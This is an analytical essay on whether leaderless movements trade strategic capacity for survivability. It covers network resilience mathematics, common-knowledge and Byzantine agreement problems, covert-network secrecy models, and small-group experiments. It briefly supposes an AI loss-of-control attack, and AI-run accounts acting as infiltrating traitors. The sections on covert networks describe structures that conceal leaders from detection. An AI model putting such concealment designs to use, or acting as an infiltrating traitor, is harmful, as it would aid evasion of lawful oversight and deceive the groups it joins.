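# Leaderless and Networked Movements: Surviving the Loss of Leaders versus Acting Strategically

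## The claim, the objection and the terms

A leaderless movement is one in which no person or body can command the participants or commit them to an agreement. It may still have informal leaders, people whom others listen to. Occupy Wall Street, several of the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 and the Hong Kong protests of 2019 all took roughly this form. "Decentralised" and "networked" are related but distinct terms. In a decentralised organisation, many units decide for themselves, though the organisation may have rules, offices and spokespeople. In a networked movement, the participants coordinate mainly through direct links, often digital ones, rather than through a formal organisation.

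Defenders of leaderless movements point to their survivability, the ability to keep existing and acting after losing leaders, members or communication links. They argue that decapitation (killing, capturing or jailing an organisation's leaders to disable it) fails against such movements because there is nobody whose removal would end the fight. Critics reply that the lack of a centre ruins a movement's strategic capacity, its ability to choose common aims, change methods as conditions change, make binding agreements and keep what it has won.

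An invented case shows both sides. Forty villages in a valley are resisting an occupying army. Each village blocks its own road, and nobody gives orders to more than one village. The army arrests every prominent person in five villages, and the other thirty-five roads stay shut. The commander then offers to leave the valley for good in return for thirty days of open roads. Most villages would accept, but nine would not, and nobody can promise that those nine will hold their fire, so he withdraws the offer. Even the willing villages had hesitated, because a village that opens its road alone takes a serious risk. Its people need to know that the other villages have heard the same terms, and that those villages know that they have heard them too. Rumour passing from village to village does not produce common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on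 without end.

The army cannot disable this resistance by removing its leaders, but it cannot make a truce with the resistance either. The dispute is over whether a movement that can survive the loss of its leaders must always be unable to make a truce. This question also matters for AI loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Survivors of an AI attack would have to act together, possibly without their leaders and most of their communications.

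### Three meanings of "leaderless"

People use the word "leaderless" for groups that have no leaders at all, groups whose leaders are hidden or easy to replace, and groups with many local leaders who have no authority over one another. These arrangements behave differently under attack. Arrests achieve little against a crowd without leaders, but they work well against hidden leaders once the police have the names. If a successor is ready, an arrest gives the police some time, and if leadership is local, the movement loses one locality.

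The arrangements also differ in how they can respond to an offer. A hidden committee can bargain through a go-between. Forty local leaders can meet and vote, if their followers will accept the result. A crowd with no leaders can do neither until it improvises a procedure.

A group can have replaceable leaders without being a network. Institutionalisation means that authority belongs to offices and rules, so there is a routine way to replace a lost leader. An army is about as hierarchical as an organisation can be, and armies plan for the death of commanders. A group can therefore survive decapitation without being leaderless, which weakens the idea that it must give up its ability to decide in order to survive such losses.

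Kinuthia Ndung'u and Wanjira Wanjiru helped organise the Kenyan protests that forced the withdrawal of a finance bill in 2024. In *What “Leaderless” Actually Means*, published in Journal of Democracy in September 2026, they objected to that label. They wrote that the uprising "was not unled", and that organisers had deliberately spread leadership out so that the state had no single public figure to buy off or bargain with in private. They argued that a movement can be both decentralised and coordinated. They are defending their own work, but the distinction holds up, because decentralisation concerns who decides and coordination concerns whether the decisions fit together. They thought the harder question was whether this combination lets a movement keep what it wins.

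A movement's description of itself is poor evidence of its structure, because some groups have reasons to exaggerate how leaderless they are. Garfinkel (2003), in *Leaderless resistance today*, examined Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, which campaigned against one of the world's largest animal-testing laboratories. A spokesperson described it as a campaign without official members, but Garfinkel pointed out that somebody was controlling the websites, giving volunteers confidential documents and e-mailing the time and place of each protest. He concluded that the campaign owed its success to a good deal of organisation.

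### The claim that leaderless groups survive

The phrase "leaderless resistance" goes back to Ulius Louis Amoss, who ran a private intelligence organisation in Baltimore and feared a Communist takeover of the United States. Louis Beam, a Klansman and later a neo-Nazi, made the phrase famous, and he says Amoss first wrote about it on 17 April 1962. *Louis Beam*, a profile by the ADL, an American group that monitors extremists, describes Beam as the idea's first important proponent. *Leaderless Resistance* (Beam, 1992), which he wrote in 1983, turned Amoss's plan against the federal government.

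He argued that most organisations are pyramids, and that surveillance can expose a pyramid's chain of command. One informer can then destroy everything below his own level and often much above it. Dividing the organisation into cells whose members do not know the other cells limits the damage. But the Communist cells he had in mind still took direction from a headquarters, which needed money and outside support, and his own movement had neither. He therefore proposed having no headquarters, with each "phantom cell" acting alone and reporting to nobody.

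Beam saw the obvious difficulty of how such cells would cooperate. He answered that people who share an outlook react to events in similar ways. They learn of events from newspapers, leaflets and computers, and they follow whoever acts first. This works only when there is one obvious thing to do. The villagers in the valley could share an identical outlook and still disagree about whether the commander was lying when he made his offer.

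The essay's historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Beam cited the committees of correspondence of the American Revolution, which he described as independent secret cells. But by his own account, the committees passed information to one another from colony to colony. The colonies also later created a central body, the Continental Congress, which raised an army and made a treaty of alliance with France.

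Garfinkel applied the term strictly, to cells with no two-way line of command above them, and agreed that such cells are hard to infiltrate. News coverage partly takes the place of a headquarters, because sympathisers copy the attacks that get reported and forget the rest. But he called a movement's adoption of the method "an admission of failure". He argued that politics requires organising and decision-making, and that the method provides neither. He also thought such movements unlikely to grow less violent with time, which makes sense if nobody in them has the authority to stop the violence.

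A better-founded version came from anthropology. In the late 1960s Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine studied several movements, including Pentecostals and Black Power groups. Gerlach (2001) recalled that the most common form of organisation they found had many separate groups, several centres of influence, and ties joining the groups together. They called this form segmentary, polycentric and integrated. They argued that it helps a movement evade repression, reach different parts of society and adapt, since groups that split from one another try different things. Because the finding concerns movements with many leaders, it does not support the idea that a movement does well with none.

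John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, an American research institute, brought the idea into military thinking. Their *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future* defined "netwar" as an emerging mode of conflict whose protagonists use network forms of organisation, doctrine, strategy and technology suited to the information age. The term covers terrorists and criminals as well as peaceful activists. RAND's *Networks and Netwars*, a book that the US Defense Department sponsored, ranges from gangs to campaigns in Burma, Mexico and Seattle. This breadth calls for caution, because a drug gang and a protest coalition may have similar communication networks even though the gang never has to get a law through parliament.

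Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom gave the claim its popular image in their 2006 book *The Starfish and the Spider*. A spider dies if it loses its head, but a starfish that loses an arm grows another, and in some species the arm grows into a second starfish. The image illustrates survival well, but it doesn't show whether a leaderless movement can act strategically.

### The objection: Freeman and Tufekci

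The classic objection came from a supporter of a largely leaderless movement. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the American feminist Freeman (1972) wrote about the women's liberation movement, whose small discussion groups had no chairperson and no rules. The groups did well at consciousness-raising, in which women talked about their lives and learned from what they heard. When they wanted to do something more specific, most took on new tasks without changing how they were organized, and then foundered.

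Her central argument is that any group of people who meet for long enough will develop a structure, so they can only choose whether to make it formal. Where there are no formal rules, power passes to friends who consult one another anyway, and the group cannot remove them because it never appointed them. Similarly, reporters want a spokesperson and will pick one themselves if the movement will not. Other members resent this "star" and attack her, and she either leaves or stops feeling answerable to them.

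Freeman saw the same weakness on the national scale. The unstructured groups could join a campaign that a structured body such as the National Organization for Women had launched, but they could not launch their own and had no way even to decide their priorities. Their ideas spread widely, but she thought that those that needed coordinated political power would not get beyond talk.

She did allow that an unstructured group can work, but only if it has a narrow task, a small and similar membership, constant communication and no member whose skills are indispensable. A large movement cannot meet those conditions. For larger groups, she proposed that members give named people authority over particular tasks, hold them to account, share authority widely, rotate the jobs, and spread information and skills. None of this puts one person in command. The measures that let a group make decisions would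 also make its office-holders easy to replace, so on her account a group could become both better at acting strategically and better able to survive the loss of leaders. She based this on experience and reasoning and did not test it.

Some in the movement disagreed. In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), Cathy Levine accepted that Freeman had written the article in good faith but called it destructive, and defended the small leaderless group as a deliberate strategy.

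Four decades later the problem returned on a much larger scale. In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci (2017) asked why movements that could fill a square within days so often failed to take the next step. Tufekci, a sociologist who grew up in Turkey, interviewed hundreds of protesters at Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013, analysed a survey of more than a thousand participants in Cairo's Tahrir Square, and watched other movements from inside.

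Tufekci's explanation begins with the tedious work that the internet removed. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, Jo Ann Robinson and two students ran off 52,000 leaflets overnight to announce a boycott of the segregated buses. Church groups, women's groups and unions got them to nearly every Black household within a day. During the year that followed, a carpool of about 325 private cars took people to and from work. Running it required many meetings, which also taught people to settle disputes, delegate and trust one another. Tufekci uses the term "network internalities" for the abilities that a group acquires by working together over time, however trivial the task. Organizers can now fill a square using a hashtag without first building any of these abilities, but their movement then faces its first hard decision when it is at its largest and has had the least practice.

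She calls the result tactical freeze, the inability of a networked movement to change course after its first rapid growth. Gezi Park is her fullest example. About 93 per cent of participants in a survey by the polling firm KONDA said they had come as ordinary citizens, not for any organisation. When the government invited a delegation to talk, nobody in the park had the authority to choose one, so the government chose the delegates. It first picked people with no connection to the protest, including television actors, and the protesters jeered. Then it invited activists and heads of organisations who had taken part. At around three in the morning, the protesters heard that the government was offering a national vote on the park's future.

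The crowd split. The next day, people spent about nine hours discussing the offer in groups of several hundred, with no rules for who could take part or how they would reach a decision. Some protesters then began to take down their tents, while others stayed. The prime minister announced that the government had made its offer and that people must leave the park, and a few hours later the police cleared it. Forums in other parks drew large crowds at first but then dwindled. Within a year the ruling party had comfortably won two elections, though the park survived, at least for a time.

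This is good evidence that a movement failed to answer an offer, but weaker evidence of why. Tufekci attributes the failure both to the protesters' lack of a way to make decisions and to a shared culture that distrusted representatives and valued the occupation for its own sake. Protesters without that distrust might have elected delegates in an afternoon. Some officials had also opposed any concession, so even a delegation with full powers might have won little. She also reports exceptions. In Spain, a small group broke away from the protest movement and founded a party, Podemos, despite much internal resistance. They were free to do so because the movement had no leaders.

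A sympathetic review, Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?*, raised the further difficulty that rallies and occupations get more attention than they deserve because they are so visible, while strikes and boycotts can be more powerful and harder to see. Anyone who watches only rallies and occupations may miss a change of tactics elsewhere.

Tufekci also has a theory of how protest moves governments. It starts from the fact that a government cannot directly observe what a movement is able to do next, and must infer it from what the movement has done. Three capacities matter most:

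- Narrative capacity is the ability to win attention and to persuade people of the movement's own account of the problem.
- Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt business as usual, to keep doing so, and to bear the reprisals.
- Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to cost politicians their seats or to force institutions to change.

A protest signals these capacities, and officials find the signal convincing when it would be hard to fake. The March on Washington of 1963 took six months to prepare, and officials could see that the people who had organized it could organize other things. Officials learn less from a march of the same size that came together through social media. They may learn very little from turnout alone. In February 2003 people marched in nearly 600 cities against the coming war in Iraq, and President George W. Bush compared the protests to a focus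 group and invaded a month later.

The capacities can grow at different speeds. Tufekci credits Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police killings, with great narrative capacity. In one poll, the share of young people who thought the police unfair to Black people rose from 42 to 63 per cent in the year after the killing of the teenager Trayvon Martin. The change was mostly among the young, and she takes this and the timing as a sign that social media played a part, though a poll cannot establish that.

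The theory can become circular. If a protest fails, one can always say afterwards that it must have signalled little capacity. To avoid this, an investigator has to measure a movement's capacity before knowing whether it won.

### Four abilities that evidence can test

Strategic capacity becomes easier to measure when it is split into the four abilities in its definition.

A movement's ability to set aims can be judged by whether its participants settle on a demand and rank it above the others. Everyone in the valley wants the army gone, but a movement also needs a procedure for deciding questions such as whether to demand compensation or a government of their own as well.

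The two traditions directly contradict each other on the ability to adapt. Gerlach and Hine found that segmented networks adapt well, and Tufekci found that networked movements freeze when they need to change tactics. Both could be right if they were looking at different things. A movement of many groups will try many methods, and some will suit new conditions, but this variety does not enable the whole movement to switch from a failing method to a better one at the same time. A fair test of adaptability must therefore be explicit about whether it concerns the individual groups or the whole movement.

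A binding agreement needs someone who can accept it on the movement's behalf, and members who opposed it must keep to its terms. This is harder in a large movement. The reviewer in Waging Nonviolence observed that ten people can talk until they reach consensus but ten thousand cannot do so in the same way, and he suggested juries of randomly chosen participants instead. The Kenyan organisers thought that having no one who could make a private deal protected them against bribery, but it also blocks a truce that most members want.

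The ability to hold gains takes the longest to observe. A government may withdraw a law and pass a similar one after the crowds go home, so a judgment made in the week of victory is not very reliable.

The four abilities describe what a movement can do internally, while Tufekci's capacities describe how it can affect others. A movement can change public opinion with hardly any of the four, but she holds that electoral and institutional pressure depends on thinking strategically as a group and keeping at it for a long time.

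### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | How many losses a pattern of links can take before messages stop arriving or members can no longer agree | The people in the model follow its rules by assumption |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether a centre helps or harms a group, because the experimenter decides by lot which groups get one | Groups are small, tasks are short and nobody is in danger |
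| Statistics on decapitation | How long real organisations last after losing a leader | Governments choose their targets, and lasting is not winning |
| Comparisons of campaigns | Whether loosely organised campaigns reach their aims less often | Circumstances may decide both the form and the result |
| Case histories | Who made an offer, who could have answered it, and what happened next | One case cannot show how common the pattern is |
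| Crisis exercises | What officials and experts do when a scenario removes their usual channels | The players know that the crisis is not real |

The most serious risk of error comes from comparing real movements, because they do not adopt their form at random. Beam himself called leaderless resistance "a child of necessity". Joosse (2014), in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*, likewise noted that those who use it are most often the weaker side in an unequal conflict. If weak movements become leaderless because they are weak, anyone who simply counts wins and losses will attribute the effects of weakness to the form. Police may also crush some leaderless groups before anyone has heard of them, which creates the opposite bias by making the form look sturdier than it is. Studies that compare organisations in the same setting, such as Marshall Ganz's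 work on rival farm workers' unions in California, avoid part of the first problem but cover only a few organisations. Experiments avoid both biases, but their stakes are so low that participants do not have to worry about whether the other side will keep a truce.

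## Mathematical models of connection and agreement under attack

Survival can be defined exactly using a network in which each member of the group is a point and two members who can pass messages directly are linked. An attack deletes points together with their links. At first a few survivors lose all their contacts, then small groups break off, and eventually the large cluster that held most of the members breaks up. After that, a movement may still have thousands of members, but a message from any of them reaches only a handful of others.

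### How many losses a network can take

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), worked out when this happens if both the links and the losses are random. Their test is to follow a link to some member of the large cluster. On average that member must have at least one further link, or the trail dies out. Following links does not lead to average members, however, since a person with eight contacts sits at the end of twice as many links as a person with four. The average number of links among members reached this way is

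κ = (mean of the squared number of links) ÷ (mean number of links)

and the large cluster exists only if κ is above 2. Now remove a share f of the members at random. Each of the κ − 1 onward links still leads to somebody with probability 1 − f, so the trail only just continues when (κ − 1)(1 − f) = 1. The breaking point is therefore

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a network whose members have four random links on average, the variance in the number of links equals the mean. The mean square is then 16 + 4 = 20, κ is 5, and 75 per cent of the members must be removed before the network breaks up. If everyone has exactly four links, κ is 4 and the threshold is 67 per cent. For networks of the first kind, the formula simplifies to 1 minus 1 over the mean number of links, as the review *Network resilience* (2020) confirms.

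The threshold overstates how sturdy such a network is. In the standard theory of random networks, about 80 per cent of the survivors still belong to the largest cluster after half the members have gone. After 70 per cent have gone, only about 31 per cent of the survivors do, although the network has not yet reached the threshold. Researchers therefore also measure the size of the largest cluster, added up over the whole course of an attack.

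A network that tolerates random losses can still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), simulated two networks, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one the links were random, so most points had roughly four. The other grew one point at a time, and new points were more likely to link to points that already had many links. This produces a "scale-free" network, in which most points have few links and a few hubs have a great many. Deleting 5 per cent of the scale-free network's points at random left the average distance between points unchanged. Deleting the 5 per cent with the most links doubled that distance, and the network broke into disconnected pieces once the best-linked 18 per cent had been deleted.

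Real networks with hubs were even more fragile under planned attack. Albert and colleagues found that a map of the Internet with 6,209 points broke up after losing its best-linked 3 per cent, and a sample of about 326,000 web pages after losing its best-linked 6.7 per cent. Yet Cohen and colleagues calculated that the Internet could lose more than 99 per cent of its points at random without breaking up. Hubs explain the difference, because planned attacks remove them first, while random losses rarely hit them.

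The contrast has been a little exaggerated. Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, reworked the proofs, ran their own simulations and concluded that the basic results are true, but that the differences between random loss and attack, and between the two types of network, are smaller than people generally think. Networks without big hubs also break up sooner under attack than under random loss, as Albert and Barabási acknowledged in a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*. Cohen, Erez and colleagues pointed out in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that an attack does serious damage even before the network reaches its breakup threshold.

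A hub in a movement need not be a leader. The person who runs the mailing list, or whose account everybody follows, may have no authority and still keep the network connected. Freeman's informal "stars" were hubs of this sort. A leaderless movement can therefore still fragment after a few dozen arrests.

### Speed and survival in a group of 100

Suppose first that a group of 100 people forms a star, in which one organiser knows the other 99 and none of them know each other. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 99 are one step apart and the rest are two steps apart, so the mean distance is 1.98. News travels fast, but if the police arrest the organiser, each of the other 99 has no remaining contacts in the group.

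If the same people form a ring, each in touch with two neighbours, a message takes 50 steps to reach the far side, and the mean distance is about 25. One arrest turns the ring into a chain and cuts nobody off, but a second will usually split it in two. A very large ring has a κ of exactly 2, so its threshold is zero, and losing even a small percentage of its members at random will break it up.

The third arrangement gives everyone four contacts chosen at random. Any member can reach four people in one step, up to 12 more in two and up to 36 more in three, so the mean distance is typically about 3.5. To cut someone off, the police must find and remove all four of that person's contacts, and a single arrest almost never separates anybody from the rest. Everyone has the same number of links, so an attacker can't use link counts to choose targets.

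This network has twice as many links as the ring, carries messages about seven times faster, and is much harder to break. It is only slightly slower than the star. A group without a centre can therefore communicate quickly and survive attack, provided that each person keeps up a few contacts and that those contacts reach across the whole group. The second condition is harder to meet, because people's friends tend to know one another.

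### Why a connected group may still fail to act

People who can pass messages to each other may still be unable to act together. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may catch.

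General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A will not move unless he knows that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B knows that A will stay put without the confirmation, but he cannot tell whether A has received it. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A cannot tell whether B has received that, and each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt.

Sending more messages never solves this. If some plan worked, there would be a version that needed the fewest messages. The sender of the last message in that version never learns whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or one of them would sometimes attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this version uses the fewest. The only plan left has no messages, and generals who began with no plan to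 attack will not attack.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explained that the generals lack common knowledge. They proved that under any plan that works, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. They also proved that when delivery is uncertain, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them, a result that *Common knowledge revisited* restates. In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern attributed the impossibility of a coordinated attack to these two facts together.

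The theorem concerns certainty, but real commanders accept risks. If the enemy catches one messenger in ten, each independently, then ten messengers carrying the same order will all be caught only once in ten billion attempts. People who meet face to face avoid the problem altogether, as do people who agreed on a fixed plan beforehand. If the forty villages in the valley had agreed before the occupation to send delegates to a certain mill on the first of each month, they would know where to go without exchanging any messages.

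Michael Chwe, a game theorist, applied the idea of common knowledge to protests. In his book *Rational Ritual* (2001), he argued that public ceremonies are useful because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. His work on networks also shows why the pattern of links matters. In one example, four people are willing to join a protest, but only if at least three of the four take part. Each knows that their own contacts are willing but knows nothing about anyone else.

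If the four people are arranged in a square, with Ann and Carl in opposite corners, Ann and Carl both know Ben and Dan but do not know each other. Ann knows that three people, including herself, are willing. But she does not know whether Carl is, and if he were unwilling, Ben would know of only one willing person besides himself and would stay at home. Ann therefore cannot count on Ben, or on Dan for the same reason, so she stays at home too. Everyone reasons in the same way and nobody protests. If instead Ann, Ben and Carl all know one another, and Dan knows only Carl, then the first three each know that all three are willing and that the other two know this too, so they can protest.

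Both arrangements have four links. The square keeps its members connected after any single arrest, but nobody in it acts. The triangle can act, but Dan is cut off if the police arrest Carl. At this scale there is a trade-off between survival and joint action, because links that form tight circles do not reach far.

The same tension appears among the 100. With four random contacts each, the whole group contains only four or five triangles on average. If they instead use their four links each to form twenty circles of five close friends, they get 200 triangles, but no message can leave a circle. One more contact outside the circle for each person would largely solve this, since news could then cross the whole group in a few steps while each circle kept its common knowledge. That resembles the joined-up groups that Gerlach and Hine described. But a truce needs common knowledge across all the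 circles. A mass meeting or a broadcast that everyone knows everyone else can hear will supply that, and neither requires anyone to be in command.

### Agreement when some members lie

In the coordinated attack problem, messages can go missing but everyone is honest. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers the opposite case, in which every message arrives but some generals are traitors who may tell different people different things. Recipients know who sent each message, and everyone notices if an expected message isn't sent. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

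Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and then hears from the second lieutenant that the commander ordered a retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must obey the order to attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have given the two lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell these cases apart, so he has to attack in both. In the second case, the other lieutenant is also loyal and follows his own order to retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal generals do different things.

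Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all the lieutenants end up with the same three reports, so applying the same rule leads them to the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f traitors. Ten members can therefore tolerate three traitors, and the forty villages could tolerate thirteen.

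No member of such a group has to be trusted, and the "commander" is only whoever is reporting at the time. To reach a decision, each general in turn reports an opinion by this method, and then all of them take a majority vote on the same set of opinions. So it is mathematically possible to decide without a leader, but the group needs a fixed list of members, a procedure that everyone knows, and time. The protesters in Gezi Park had no such list or procedure, and they had little time.

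When ten generals guard against three traitors, the original procedure takes 3,609 messages to pass on a single opinion, though computer scientists have since found procedures that need fewer. The original procedure also requires every general to be able to reach every other directly, which members of the sturdy network of 100 people with four contacts each cannot do. If two of a member's four contacts are traitors who repeat the same lie, the member hears one version from two people and another from the other two, and has no way of choosing between them. The 3f + 1 rule would allow a fully linked group of 100 to tolerate 33 traitors, but two traitors in the wrong places can defeat the four-contact network, even though it could lose most of its members at random before breaking up.

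If nobody can forge or alter a signed message, agreement becomes possible for any number of generals and any number of traitors. The second lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat, because it would need the commander's signature. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, see that he is a traitor and fall back on a rule they chose in advance. Members with only a few contacts benefit too, because one honest contact can pass on a signed message and the liars cannot forge another, however many there are.

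Signatures only guarantee that loyal members see the same information. Traitors who hold most of the votes can still win, and a movement that anyone may join puts no limit on how many traitors enter, whether they are police informers or accounts run by an AI. Members also need to check signatures by a method the enemy has not captured, and groups have to set that up before the attack, as with the meeting at the mill.

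### The trade-off between secrecy and communication

In the models discussed so far, additional links have almost no downside. But for a group in hiding they are dangerous, because whoever catches one member may find that member's contacts. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the structure that best balances communication and secrecy.

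They scored each structure on efficiency and secrecy. Efficiency falls as the total distance between members grows (summarised in Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2021, *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders*). On the usual scale, it equals 1 divided by the mean distance. Secrecy is the share of the group that remains hidden when the police detect one member and that member's contacts. The best structure has the highest product of the two scores.

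The secrecy formulas appear in a piece of software, *R/secrecy.R*, whose documentation credits them to this work. If the police are equally likely to detect anyone, a group with n members and m links scores (n² − n − 2m)/n². In a second version, people with more links are more likely to be detected. Applied to groups of 100, the formulas give these results, where a wheel is a ring of 99 people plus an organiser who is in touch with all of them:

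| Structure | Mean distance | Secrecy if everyone runs the same risk | Secrecy if risk rises with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1.98 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Wheel | 1.96 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Ring | 25.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Four random links each | about 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lindelauf and colleagues found that when everyone runs the same risk, the best structure is either a star or a group in which everyone knows everyone. The choice depends on how likely the police are to notice a conversation between a detected member and a contact. For 100 members, the star is better if the police notice more than half of these conversations. The fully linked group scores zero in the table because the table assumes that the police notice all of them. When well-connected people run more risk, the best structure is a wheel or a reinforced ring.

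The star's high score exposes a weakness in the measure. Since every member is in contact with the organiser, the police find him whichever member they catch, but the formula counts him as only one person out of 100. A group can therefore score 0.97 for secrecy and lose its only means of communication at the first arrest. The wheel keeps its members as close together as the star does, but if the organiser disappears, the other 99 can still pass messages around their ring, though slowly. A group can evidently rely on a centre in ordinary times and still survive its loss.

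Other models study how a leader can hide in a network. In *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), a leader designs a network and chooses a place in it, knowing that an opponent will attack one point. The best design is either a ring or a connected core with outer members attached to it, and in the second the leader hides among the outer members. Waniek and colleagues designed a network in which an inner circle of "captains" passes on the leaders' influence. They proved that every captain ranks above every leader on the three standard measures of importance in a network, so the group looks leaderless from outside even though it has leaders, and police who target whoever looks most central will arrest captains first.

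*Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) drew on two real covert groups, the one behind the Bali bombing and a heroin ring in New York, and concluded that networks which balance secrecy against information stand up well to attacks on their best-connected members. Two cases are limited evidence, and the sociologist Nick Crossley has noted that covert networks vary a good deal in structure because they keep secrets in different ways and operate under very different conditions, which makes any single "best" design doubtful. Lindelauf and colleagues also considered only networks in which a message can get from anyone to anyone, so their model does not cover Beam's phantom cells, which have given up communication entirely.

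### What the models leave out

The loyal generals all want to agree. Lamport and colleagues observed that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. The nine villages that reject the truce would call accepting it a bad decision. No theorem about messages covers the possibility that these villages are loyal, receive every message, and accept that the vote was 31 to 9, but keep shooting because they think the truce is a trap.

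The models also rest on assumptions about who is trustworthy. A loyal member is one who follows the procedure, and the guarantee holds as long as the number of traitors stays below a certain limit. People under attack don't know how many traitors there are. They may mistake an honest opponent of the truce for an informer, or abandon a sound procedure because they suspect the enemy has corrupted it.

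Finally, the members in these models do not adapt or learn. The networks never recruit, and survivors do not look for new contacts after a round of arrests. Real groups do both, which makes them sturdier than the thresholds suggest. On the other hand, the models treat members with the same links as interchangeable, so they count the loss of the only experienced negotiator as the loss of one member in 100. Members also do not get better at deciding together with practice. Tufekci thought the ability to decide together was what networked movements most lacked, and researchers can observe it only in groups of real people.

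## Laboratory experiments on groups with and without a centre

Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at MIT, began comparing groups with and without a centre in the 1940s, and his student Harold Leavitt ran the experiment that later researchers built on.

### Five people and one shared symbol

Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, seated 100 undergraduates in twenty groups of five around a partitioned table. Each person had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The members had to find it by passing written notes through slots in the partitions. A trial ended when all five had thrown a switch for the symbol they thought was right, and each group did 15 trials.

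Leavitt blocked some of the slots to create four patterns and tested five groups on each. In his wheel, four people could write only to a fifth in the middle. It had no rim, so it matches the star in the models above. In the Y, the person in the middle could write to three others, one of whom relayed notes to and from the fifth member. The chain was a line, and the circle was a ring in which everyone was equally central.

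| Average result | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial, in seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest notes in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of one's own job, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Times varied so much from group to group that Leavitt doubted he had properly tested speed, although the gap between the best trials of the wheel and the circle was too large to be due to chance. By the fourth or fifth trial, wheel groups had usually settled into a routine in which everyone sent their symbols to the person in the middle, who sent back the answer. Circle groups never settled into a routine. Most of their members said they had kept sending notes until they received the answer or could work it out.

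The circle groups had enough links to finish quickly but no plan for using them. Leavitt calculated that if everyone wrote at the same speed, circle members could finish in three rounds of simultaneous notes, the minimum for five people in any pattern. This would take 14 notes, but even their best trials took about 20. When Leavitt asked how their group could improve, 17 of the 25 circle members wanted better planning or organisation. Yet the five circle groups had sent only 15 notes about organisation in total, compared with 45 in the wheel groups. He thought the circle's leadership struggles never ended because members had no time to resolve them.

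Leavitt appointed no leaders and seated people at random, but 23 of the 25 people in the wheel groups named the person in the middle as their leader, and the other two named nobody. Sitting in the middle was enough for someone to be seen as the leader, whereas Freeman argued that informal leaders emerge among friends who consult one another.

The wheel also had drawbacks. People in the middle rated their enjoyment at 97 out of 100 on average, while the averages for the outer seats ranged from 20 to 42.5. In one wheel group, the person in the middle mistook incoming notes for answers and passed them on, which left everyone stuck for several trials. Circle members made the most errors but corrected 61 per cent of them, a higher share than in any other pattern.

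Members could also take a shortcut by writing down only the symbol missing from their card. Somebody discovered this in two circle groups and four wheel groups. All five members adopted it in both circle groups, but only one of the four wheel groups adopted it fully, and in at least one wheel group a member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. Six groups are too few to prove anything, but they illustrate how a centre can block a better method as well as spread one.

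### The cost of getting organised

In *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, Guetzkow and Simon (1955) separated how a group organises itself from how well it then performs the task, which Leavitt had measured together. They found that the pattern of links mainly affected how groups organised themselves. Wheel groups did so easily, while most circle groups never managed it. But groups that found an efficient division of work performed about equally well whatever their pattern. On this evidence, a group without a built-in centre can match one that has it, once its members have worked out a procedure. This supports Tufekci's view that movements need practice in deciding together before their first crisis.

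More time does not always help a group organise itself. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same communication pattern for several days. Where everyone could write to everyone, most groups settled into having each person inform all the others, and groups with a centre used it. Where each person could write to several others but not to all, the groups appeared completely disorganised. The sturdy network of 100 people with four contacts each is also only partly linked, so it may have the same problem.

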